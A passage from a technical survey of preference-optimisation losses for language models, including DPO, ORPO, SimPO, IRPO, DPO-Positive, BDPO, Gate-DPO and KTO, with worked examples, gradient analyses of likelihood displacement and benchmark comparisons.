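For the invented pair, $P_w$ is 0.29 and $P_l$ is 0.15, so the odds are 0.40 and 0.18. The difference in log-odds is 0.80, which gives the preference term a weight of $\sigma(-0.80)$, or 0.31.

When token probabilities are low, the odds are close to the probabilities, and the preference term is close to SimPO's with β = 1 and γ = 0. The two terms differ more when the model is confident. For typical token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the log-probabilities differ by 0.25 and the log-odds by 1.35. Hong and colleagues chose odds because a small gap in probability then gives a low loss, so training suppresses the rejected response less.

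The gradient of each log-odds term is $1/(1-P)$ times the gradient of the average log-probability. This factor grows with probability, from 1.1 at $P = 0.1$ to 10 at $P = 0.9$, although Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when a response is improbable.

The likelihood term dominates in practice. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their main models. With λ = 0.1, the loss pushes up the preferred response's average log-probability with a strength of 1.04 and pushes down the rejected response's with a strength of 0.04. ORPO is therefore closer to SFT with a mild penalty than to DPO, and it depends on the preferred responses being worth imitating.

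### How summed log-ratios can reward length

DPO's score is a sum over tokens. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in the invented pair by 0.05. The preferred response gains 2 in total and the rejected one gains 1.25, so the margin widens by 0.75 although both gain the same amount per token. Preferred responses are usually longer, so DPO can lower its loss partly by favouring whatever long answers have in common.

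To test for this effect, Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between length and average log-probability on held-out responses. It was 0.82 after SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after standard SimPO. The SFT model's correlation was similar to standard SimPO's. They suggest that DPO's correlation is between the two SimPO values because subtracting the reference log-probability removes part of the effect of length.

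This correlation does not determine how long the model's own answers will be. SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval were longer than DPO's in three of four settings, by up to 26%. More direct evidence comes from removing the normalisation. On the Mistral model trained with UltraFeedback's responses, the average answer then grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9%. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1%, but the answers became slightly shorter, so verbosity can't fully explain the drop in win rate. Part of the drop could also come from β no longer suiting the scale of the margins, since summed margins are far larger than per-token ones.

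Correcting win rates for length changes the ranking of methods. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, CPO had a higher ordinary win rate than DPO, 28.8% to 24.9%, but its answers averaged 3,245 characters compared with DPO's 1,808. After the correction, DPO led 26.8% to 23.8%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with responses ranked by ArmoRM, a stronger reward model, DPO and SimPO tied at 47.5% by ordinary win rate, but SimPO led 53.7% to 48.2% after the correction.

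### The claims of 2024

Hong and colleagues trained three pretrained models with ORPO on UltraFeedback. Their AlpacaEval 2.0 scores, without length correction, were 6.4% for Phi-2, 9.4% for Llama-2-7B and 12.2% for the better of two Mistral-7B models. Meta's chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 5.0%. Zephyr-Beta, which its developers trained from the same Mistral model with SFT and DPO, scored 11.0%, within sampling error of the better ORPO-trained Mistral model.

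The ORPO team's own DPO baselines were much weaker. Phi-2 reached only 0.8% after SFT and DPO, and Llama-2-7B produced answers that the team could not evaluate. DPO had already worked well for Zephyr, so these failures probably reflect poor settings. In smaller experiments on HH-RLHF, scored by a reward model, ORPO won 71% of comparisons with DPO at 1.3 billion parameters but only 42% at 125 million.

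Meng and colleagues compared more methods on stronger models. In two settings, they applied SFT to a base model and then trained it on UltraFeedback's responses. In the other two, they sampled five responses to each prompt from an instruction-tuned model and used PairRM, a small reward model, to select the best and the worst. The last column gives the average length in characters of AlpacaEval answers.

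| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, ordinary | Arena-Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SFT | DPO | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 1,477 |
| | ORPO | 14.7 | 12.2 | 7.0 | 1,475 |
| | SimPO | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 1,868 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 | 1,808 |
| | ORPO | 24.5 | 24.9 | 20.8 | 2,022 |
| | SimPO | 32.1 | 34.8 | 21.0 | 2,193 |
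| Llama-3-8B, SFT | DPO | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 | 1,585 |
| | ORPO | 12.2 | 10.6 | 10.8 | 1,628 |
| | SimPO | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 | 1,795 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 | 1,883 |
| | ORPO | 28.5 | 27.4 | 25.8 | 1,888 |
| | SimPO | 44.7 | 40.5 | 33.8 | 1,825 |

SimPO's length-controlled lead over DPO ranges from 3.8 to 6.4 points, with a sampling error of about 2 points or slightly less on each difference. Its Arena-Hard lead on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is too small to distinguish from chance. ORPO trailed DPO on the length-controlled measure every time. It started from the same SFT models as the other losses. Meng and colleagues report that it did worse when it started from the base models, which weakens the case for single-stage training.

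Removing SimPO's required margin by setting γ to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% on the Mistral SFT model, but only from 32.1% to 30.9% on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Raising γ kept increasing the share of held-out pairs that SimPO's score ordered correctly, even after the win rate had begun to fall.

Meng and colleagues also tuned SimPO more widely than DPO, searching 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and three values of β for DPO, in addition to the learning rate. According to Gupta and colleagues, developers choose SimPO's settings by the win rate on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, so a wider search is more likely to find a setting that does well by luck. A later controlled test retuned ORPO and SimPO on equal terms.

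Human votes on Chatbot Arena give SimPO some independent support. Gemma-2-9B-it rose from 36th to 25th after SimPO training, and in September 2024 the SimPO-trained model ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

Chat benchmarks can miss damage to other skills. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 68.7% to 50.7% after SimPO and 49.8% after DPO, but only to 64.6% after ORPO. DPO's reference model preserved maths accuracy no better than SimPO's small learning rate did. In the later runs with ArmoRM, adding a likelihood term to SimPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

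### Bending the score

AlphaPO keeps SimPO's average and required margin but changes how the score depends on probability:

$$r_\alpha(x,y) = \beta\,\frac{1 - P^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

As α approaches zero, this becomes SimPO's score. For other values of α, the gradient with respect to a response's average log-probability is multiplied by $P^{-\alpha}$. With α = 0.25, this factor is 1.37 for the preferred response in the invented pair and 1.60 for the rejected one. A positive α therefore gives the less probable response a larger gradient, while ORPO's odds give the more probable one a larger gradient. If the model has ranked a pair wrongly, the less probable response is the preferred one, so a positive α increases its probability more strongly.

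A positive α also widens the difference between the two scores, so the weight on correctly ordered pairs falls sooner during training. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the invented pair's weight falls from 0.44 to 0.30.

Gupta and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models on ranked responses that the models had generated themselves. AlphaPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 42.1% with SimPO to 45.4%, and they report relative gains over SimPO of 7% to 10% for this model and Mistral. On Gemma-2-9B, AlphaPO's length-controlled win rate was slightly higher than SimPO's, but its Arena-Hard result was slightly lower. Small positive values of α worked best. These results are at most suggestive evidence for changing the score, because the Llama gain of 3.3 points is less than twice its sampling error and AlphaPO has an extra setting to tune.

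### When the reference model is poor

A reference model that gives bad answers can limit training. Meng and colleagues saw signs of this on the Mistral SFT model, where a smaller β let the policy move further from its starting point and improved the win rate. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger starting model, a large β sometimes worked better.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, respond to this problem by replacing the reference model with two hypothetical policies, one that wrote the preferred responses and one that wrote the rejected ones. Their objective rewards the model for staying close to the first and moving away from the second. Following DPO's derivation, they obtain

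$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IRPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[M - \rho(x,y_w) + \rho(x,y_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \rho(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{win}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{lose}}(y \mid x)}$$

Neither policy is available, so IRPO trains a classifier to estimate the probability $d$ that a response belongs to the preferred set, and uses $\log\frac{d}{1-d}$ as ρ. If the classifier gives the preferred response 80% and the rejected one 40%, the required margin is 1.79. If it gives them 55% and 45%, the margin is 0.40. IRPO requires a wider margin when the difference between the responses is clear and a narrower one when it is doubtful, whereas SimPO uses the same γ for both.

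The objective's penalty fails to discourage gibberish. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ times $\pi_{\text{win}}/\pi_{\text{lose}}$, and this ratio can still be near 1 for gibberish that both hypothetical policies would almost never write. A reference model discourages gibberish by giving it a tiny probability.

Jang and colleagues report gains over DPO of up to 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. The largest gain is in ordinary win rate on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the length-controlled gain is 2.7 points. IRPO with length normalisation beat SimPO on length-controlled win rate in one of four settings, 52.3% to 50.7%, and SimPO beat IRPO with and without normalisation in the other three. The Mistral SFT model, the weakest starting model, should have benefited most from training without a reference model. IRPO without length normalisation scored 12.9% on it, below DPO's 15.1%,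 while the normalised version reached 17.8% and SimPO 21.8%. The four comparisons don't vary the quality of the reference model while holding everything else fixed, so they don't test the main argument directly.

The case for IRPO over SimPO is stronger on total training time. SimPO took 1.5 hours per run on 16 A100 GPUs, compared with 2 hours for DPO and 3.7 for IRPO including its classifier. But searching for γ added far more time than SimPO saved by dropping the reference model, because Jang and colleagues tried 18 combinations of settings for SimPO and three each for DPO and IRPO. The totals were 27 hours for SimPO, 6 for DPO and 11 for IRPO.

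## What happens to the preferred response when the rejected one is pushed down

Pairwise losses reward a gap between two responses, which can widen even as both become less probable. In the invented pair from the first section, the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −47. If further training moved these to −55 and −60, the log-ratio margin $h$ would grow from 4 to 12, and DPO's loss at β = 0.1 would fall from 0.51 to 0.26, but the preferred response would become about 150 times less likely. Moving the log-probabilities to −45 and −50 instead would give the same loss and make the preferred response about 150 times more likely.

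IPO keeps the margin near a target but doesn't determine the responses' absolute log-probabilities either. Its loss is zero when they are −45 and −43, and also when they are −55 and −53. Only a term that depends on the preferred response alone, such as ORPO's likelihood term, distinguishes the two outcomes.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as training that lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred responses. They call the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

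### Why the rejected response can dominate

One explanation starts from the gradient with respect to each response's probability. The DPO loss pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with the same strength, $c = \beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$. Since the derivative of $\log \pi$ is $1/\pi$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{c}{\pi_w}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} = \frac{c}{\pi_l}$$

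where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The gradient on the rejected response is therefore $\pi_w/\pi_l$ times as large as the one on the preferred response. At −55 and −60, that is about 150 times. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, add that for β below 1 the rejected response's gradient grows without limit as its probability approaches zero, because $c$ shrinks more slowly than $1/\pi_l$ grows. They conclude that DPO gradually turns into mere suppression of rejected responses.

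In an illustrative experiment, a small network chose among ten responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. The preferred responses gained probability at first, then lost it to the two unseen ones. The network trained on the same few pairs for 500 epochs, though, whereas language models usually make one pass through the data.

The ratio overstates the imbalance, because training adjusts the network's weights and not the probabilities themselves. A steep gradient per unit of probability partly reflects how little probability an unlikely response has left to lose. To see when the preferred response falls, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. A small step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by approximately

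$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx \eta c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx \eta c\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The margin changes by $\eta c\,\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred response loses probability whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This can happen only when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger.

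The softmax contributes to this difference in size. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, which is 0.05 for a token with 95% probability and 0.95 for one with 5%. SFT on the preferred responses makes their tokens more likely and so shrinks their gradients, while suppressing a rejected response enlarges its gradients. The rejected response's gradient can therefore come to dominate, but it lowers the preferred response's probability only if the two gradients share a direction in weight space.

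Yan and colleagues argue that reward models avoid the problem because their loss has equal and opposite gradients on the two rewards. DPO's loss also has equal and opposite gradients on its own two scores. The difference is that a reward model can lower both scores without consequence, whereas a policy that lowers the probabilities of two responses must raise the probabilities of others.

### Preferring "No" to "Never"

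Earlier work attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between training examples or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary for displacement. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and each answer was a single token. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability. The table gives averages over ten prompts.

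| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens of different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |

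When the preferred and rejected tokens had opposite meanings, the probability mostly went to harmless variants of the preferred one, such as "yes" in lower case. When they had similar meanings, it often went to a token with the opposite meaning. The results were much the same with IPO and with models that had not undergone SFT.

The cause is how a model computes logits. The network summarises the context as a vector, called the hidden embedding. Each token also has a vector, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$, the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the logit of every other token whose unembedding has a positive inner product with that direction.

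A simplified example, not from the paper, shows why this can favour "Yes". The tokens lie on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never", a more emphatic refusal than "No", at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Going from "Never" to "No" therefore moves towards agreement. A step of size 1 in that direction changes the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −2, −1 and +1.

| Step size | No (preferred) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Margin of No over Never |
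|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 5% | 10% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 53% | 1% | 46% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.1% | 86% | 4.8 |

The loss improves at every step while the model changes its answer. Real training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which helps the preferred token, so the change may be smaller than this. If the logits could move independently, the preferred token would always gain probability.

### Predicting which pairs cause displacement

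Longer responses have a hidden embedding at every position. To keep the analysis tractable, Razin and colleagues treated these embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely. They derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \|S_w\|^2$$

$S_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the preferred response, and $S_l$ is the sum over the rejected one. The formula has the same form as the condition above, with embeddings in place of gradients. The score is zero if the two sums are identical, negative if they are perpendicular, and $\|S_w\|^2$ if $S_l$ points the same way as $S_w$ with twice the magnitude. Embeddings of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so pairs with a long rejected response tend to score high.

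To test the score, the team ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each subset. The log-probability of the preferred responses always fell more when the model was trained on a subset with higher scores, and it rose when the model was trained on those with the lowest scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other and the similarity of the final embeddings, did not predict the falls.

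### Training models to refuse, and getting compliance

The same team then tested displacement in a setting where it could cause harm. They gave unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench to Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each model wrote two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as preferred. When both or neither of the responses were refusals, a small reward model chose between them. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

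Training meant only to increase refusals reduced them. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the prompts had produced two refusals. Training on these pairs pushed one refusal below another, which is the "No" over "Never" problem on a larger scale. The models had written these responses themselves, so unfamiliar text can't explain the result.

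Refusal rates also dropped when the team trained only on pairs of two refusals or only on pairs of two compliant answers. Adding a likelihood term for the preferred response prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when the team kept more.

The filter mostly kept pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, the only pairs that directly train a model to refuse. Part of the filter's success may therefore come from removing irrelevant comparisons. A developer could try simply discarding pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply. DPO on separately collected responses with human labels caused no displacement either.

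### Probability that collects on the model's favourites

In ordinary chat data, it is harder to tell which answers gain probability. Ren and Sutherland's work on learning dynamics suggests that the freed probability goes to outputs that were already likely, which is the squeezing effect described earlier for single tokens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* measured this on Pythia-410M, a small open model, trained with DPO on HH-RLHF. Log-probability fell by 11.9 for preferred responses, 26.4 for rejected ones and 27.6 for unrelated ones, but rose by 5.9 for the model's own most likely outputs.

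The margin grew by 14.5, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought training was succeeding. As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland had proposed training on both the preferred and the rejected responses during SFT, before DPO. In this setting, the preferred responses still fell by 12.2. Other remedies change the preference loss.

### Holding up the preferred response

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, penalises the fall directly. Write $u_w$ and $u_l$ for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses to the reference model, so that $h = u_w - u_l$. The loss is

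$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[u_w - u_l - \lambda \max(0, -u_w)\big]\Big)$$

The penalty applies only when the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model. The loss then pushes the preferred response up $1+\lambda$ times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. Above the reference level, the loss is the same as DPO's. Even with the penalty, the loss can still fall while the preferred response becomes less likely. With $\lambda = 5$, this happens if the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected response's falls by more than 6.

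A second option is to add an SFT loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

The push on the preferred response then has strength $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) + \alpha$. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, this is 1.05 at the start of training, compared with 0.05 for the push on the rejected response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, object that training is then mostly SFT and that the model can drift far from the reference model. When they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, this loss drove the preferred responses' probability towards 100%. So many repetitions exaggerate the effect, but they show which way the loss pushes that probability.

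Their own method, Bounded DPO (BDPO), limits how much the loss can gain from the rejected response. It replaces the policy's probability for that response with a mixture of the policy and the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[u_w - \log(\lambda e^{u_l} + 1 - \lambda)\big]\Big)$$

With λ = 0.5, the second term cannot fall below log 0.5, or about −0.69, however unlikely the rejected response becomes. The bracket starts at zero, so if a pair's loss only decreases, its preferred response keeps at least half of its reference probability. Training on many pairs doesn't guarantee this, because the average loss can fall while some preferred responses fall below half.

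The bound also removes most of the negative signal early. Once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 2, or 0.08 per token for a 25-token response, the push on it is only 12% as strong as the push on the preferred response. After that, BDPO is close to SFT with less weight on pairs the model has already learnt.

Cho and colleagues compared the three remedies with DPO on GSM8K and on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check. The figures are percentages.

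| Loss | IFEval, Qwen2.5-0.5B | IFEval, Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO plus likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| BDPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

BDPO scored highest each time, but chance could explain the margins. IFEval accuracy has a sampling error of nearly 2 points, and each configuration had only one run.

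### Easing the push on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[u_w - f u_l]\big)$$

In the first-order formula above, this replaces $g_w \cdot g_l$ with $f\,g_w \cdot g_l$ in the preferred response's change. Lowering $f$ therefore helps the preferred response whenever $g_w \cdot g_l$ is positive, but usually shrinks the margin. In an SFT version of Llama-3-8B, $g_w \cdot g_l$ was positive for 71% of UltraFeedback's test pairs. In some of those pairs, the two responses are identical or nearly identical, including one pair where both are "Female."

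A small change in $f$ had a large effect. At $f = 0.95$, perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. At $f = 1.05$, which strengthens the push on the rejected response, Llama-3-8B soon produced unreadable text. Yan and colleagues tried the same idea as Flex-DPO, which gives each response its own β. In their poem-writing task, with β = 0.1 for the preferred response, lowering the rejected response's β brought consistent gains only down to about 0.08.

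A fixed factor treats all rejected responses alike, although the squeezing effect is worst for those that are already improbable. Gate-DPO, the method in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weakens the push only for these:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gate}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta[u_w - g\,u_l]\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.1)\big)$$

In the basic version, $s$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected response. The gate $g$ is 0.99 when $s$ is 20%, 0.5 at 10% and 0.08 at 5%. The gradient treats $g$ as a constant, so training can't lower the loss by changing $g$. A second version calculates $s$ from the response's less probable tokens, which an average can hide.

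On Pythia-410M, preferred responses rose by 1.2 with the basic gate instead of falling by 11.9, and unrelated responses fell by only 1.4. The margin grew by 8.5 instead of 14.5. In the same test, preferred responses still fell by 10.6 with DPO-Shift, but by only about 1 with IPO. Preferred responses rose under the gate in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The evidence that the answers improved is weaker. Judge models preferred the gated versions in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but there were only 30 prompts, so the standard error of a single win rate is about 9 points.

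Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, instead penalise rejected tokens for becoming too improbable. For a rejected token with probability $p$, the penalty is

$$0.1 \times \big[\log\big(1 + e^{-\log p - 1.25}\big)\big]^{2.5}$$

It is about 0.004 for a token with 90% probability, 0.04 at 29% and 2.1 at 1%. The full loss has no reference model, and adds a likelihood term for the preferred response and a term that widens the per-token margin up to a cut-off. Many rejected tokens already have low probabilities before preference training begins, so the floor also raises the probability of some real mistakes.

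On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions whose answers a judge model marks out of 10, Gemma-3-4B scored 6.15 with SLIME and 5.15 with DPO. Removing the floor lowered SLIME's score to 5.74, and removing the likelihood term lowered it to 5.21. But changing the exponent from 2.5 to 2 or 3 lowered the score about as much as removing the floor did, to 5.76 and 5.66 respectively. All the runs used one random seed, so the benefit of the floor could be noise. On Llama-3.2-3B, SLIME beat DPO on MT-Bench but scored lower on Arena-Hard, with 9.7 against DPO's 11.1.

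Other methods push some tokens in a response harder than others. TIS-DPO, for example, estimates how much each token matters by comparing the predictions of two contrasting models, and weights the tokens accordingly.

These losses respond differently when the log-probabilities of the invented pair fall from −50 and −47 to −55 and −60. The last column compares the downward push on the rejected response with the upward push on the preferred one after this change. Every row uses β = 0.1 except SLIME's, which is calculated as if every token in a response were equally probable.

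| Loss | Loss before | Loss after | Push on rejected ÷ push on preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.51 | 0.26 | 1 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| DPO plus likelihood term, α = 1 | 50.5 | 55.3 | 0.02 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.82 | almost 0 |
| DPO-Shift, $f$ = 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Gate-DPO | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| SLIME | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.52 |

DPO-Shift and SLIME still reward this move, although they may prevent it in practice by changing the balance of each update.

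### When a fall does no harm

The preferred response in this example had a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²² before the move and 10⁻²⁴ after it, so no user would have seen that exact text in either case. A model can phrase a good answer in many ways, and a drop in the probability of one phrasing is harmless if equally good phrasings become more likely.

The RLHF objective can even require the preferred response's probability to fall, since its optimal policy scales reference probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 1, 1% of the reference model's responses have a reward of 2 and the rest have 0. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy makes the preferred response about 220 times less likely than under the reference model, because nearly all the probability moves to the better responses. This can easily happen when a weaker model wrote the preferred response. However,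 a preference pair contains no information about those better responses, so DPO may lower the preferred response's probability by the right amount but raise the probability of the wrong responses.

Experiments on general chat partly support the view that displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues accept that it may be, since DPO has made many models better at following instructions. With $f = 0.95$, Yang and colleagues' method made preferred responses far more likely than DPO did, but it did not beat DPO on MT-Bench. It scored 6.44 against DPO's 6.51 on Llama-3-8B, and both scored 6.88 on Qwen2-7B. Lowering $f$ to 0.5 cut the method's scores to 6.12 and 6.15. Some settings beat DPO, such as $f = 0.9$ on Llama at 6.74, but no fixed value did so on Qwen. Yang and colleagues also report better win rates than DPO, but their judge saw the dataset's reference answer and considered how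 close each response came to it, which favours a method designed to keep such answers likely.

DPO does not always lower the log-probability of preferred responses by much. In the Gate-DPO experiments, ordinary DPO lowered it by only 0.06 on LLaMA-7B with HH-RLHF, and raised it by 1.1 on the same model with UltraFeedback. The fall on HH-RLHF was 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B, a model of similar size.

The refusal experiment is the clearest evidence that displacement can be dangerous, because probability moved from one kind of answer to another. The danger is probably greatest when both responses in a pair are of the same kind and the model could easily give the opposite kind. Developers can't detect this shift from the preferred responses' log-probability alone, but they can by sampling answers before and after training and classifying them, as Razin and colleagues did with refusals.

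## Comparing two responses or scoring each one alone

If training makes both responses less likely by the same factor, DPO's loss stays the same, but a pointwise loss would change because it scores each response against a fixed standard, such as its probability under the reference model.

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, sort eight losses by this distinction and compare them under the same conditions. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores that a loss $\ell$ computes for the two responses to a prompt, the loss is pairwise when

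$$\ell(s_w + c,\; s_l + c) = \ell(s_w, s_l) \quad \text{for every } c$$

A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so its gradients on those scores always add up to zero. This is true of DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's preference term, each for the score it uses. A preference label doesn't indicate whether both responses are good or both are bad, and a pointwise loss requires an assumption about this that a pairwise loss does not.

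### Five losses and the standards they assume

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no pairs at all. Each training example is a prompt and one response, labelled good or bad. With $u$ for the response's log-ratio to the reference model, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(u - z_0))\big] & \text{if the response is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\big[1 - \sigma(\beta(z_0 - u))\big] & \text{if it is bad} \end{cases}$$

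The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for having more labels of one kind than the other. The baseline $z_0$ estimates how far the policy has moved from the reference model overall. To compute it, KTO matches prompts in a batch with responses to other prompts, averages their log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when computing the gradient. If $z_0$ is 5, a good response with a log-ratio of 2 is still below the baseline, so making all text more likely isn't enough to make the loss small.

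KTO is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive to changes further from it. KTO assumes that the value of a response follows a similar curve. Responses at the baseline affect the model most, and the effect shrinks with distance on either side, so a response very far on the wrong side has little influence. This protects against wrong labels but makes the model slow to learn from hard examples.

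APO-Zero, from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' work on anchored preference optimisation, has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-Zero}} = -\sigma(\beta u_w) + \sigma(\beta u_l)$$

Apart from a constant, this is KTO with equal weights and the baseline fixed at zero. It assumes that the preferred response is better than what the model usually writes, and so should become more probable than it was under the reference model. APO-Down, a companion loss from the same paper, lowers the probability of both responses and is meant for a model that already writes better answers than those in the dataset.

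Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), by Chen, He and colleagues (2024), treats training as a classification problem. The log-ratio should reveal whether a response came from an ideal policy or from the reference model. The preferred response serves as an example of the ideal policy, and both responses serve, at half weight, as examples of the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(\beta u_w) - \tfrac12 \log\sigma(-\beta u_w) - \tfrac12 \log\sigma(-\beta u_l)$$

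The two terms for the preferred response balance when $\sigma(\beta u_w) = 2/3$. At β = 0.1, this happens at a log-ratio of 6.9, where the response is about 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model. The rejected response's log-ratio has no lower limit.

Cal-DPO, or calibrated DPO, adds a target for each response to a pairwise term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(u_w - u_l) + \Big(u_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(u_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

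Cal-DPO assumes that every preferred response should have the same positive reward and every rejected one the same negative reward. Gorbatovski and colleagues class it as pointwise, although its first term compares the two responses. That classification is fair with the settings they eventually chose. At β = 0.0003, the target rewards are about +1,667 and −1,667, so the gradient of each squared term with respect to its reward starts at about 3,333 in magnitude, while that of the pairwise term never exceeds 1.

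Aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) uses ORPO's odds but applies them to each response separately. Its preference term simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log P_w - \log(1 - P_l)$$

where $P_w$ and $P_l$ are again the exponentials of the average log-probabilities. The first part is ordinary likelihood training, and the second is unlikelihood training applied to a whole response instead of a token. ASFT assumes that a good response should have token probabilities near 1 and a bad one near 0, whatever the prompt. ORPO's preference term equals this expression plus $\log[P_w(1-P_l) + P_l(1-P_w)]$, which couples the two responses and makes the loss pairwise.

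### A partial hold on the preferred response

The invented pair from the first section has log-ratios of +2 and −2. The table shows how each loss changes when both log-ratios fall by 10, and when they fall to −3 and −15, as in the previous section's displacement example. All the log-ratio losses use β = 0.1, and KTO uses equal weights and a baseline of zero. The equal-shift column omits ASFT because its score is not a log-ratio.

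| Loss | Original pair | Both lowered by 10 | Displaced pair | Displaced pair: push down on rejected ÷ push up on preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 1 |
| KTO | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
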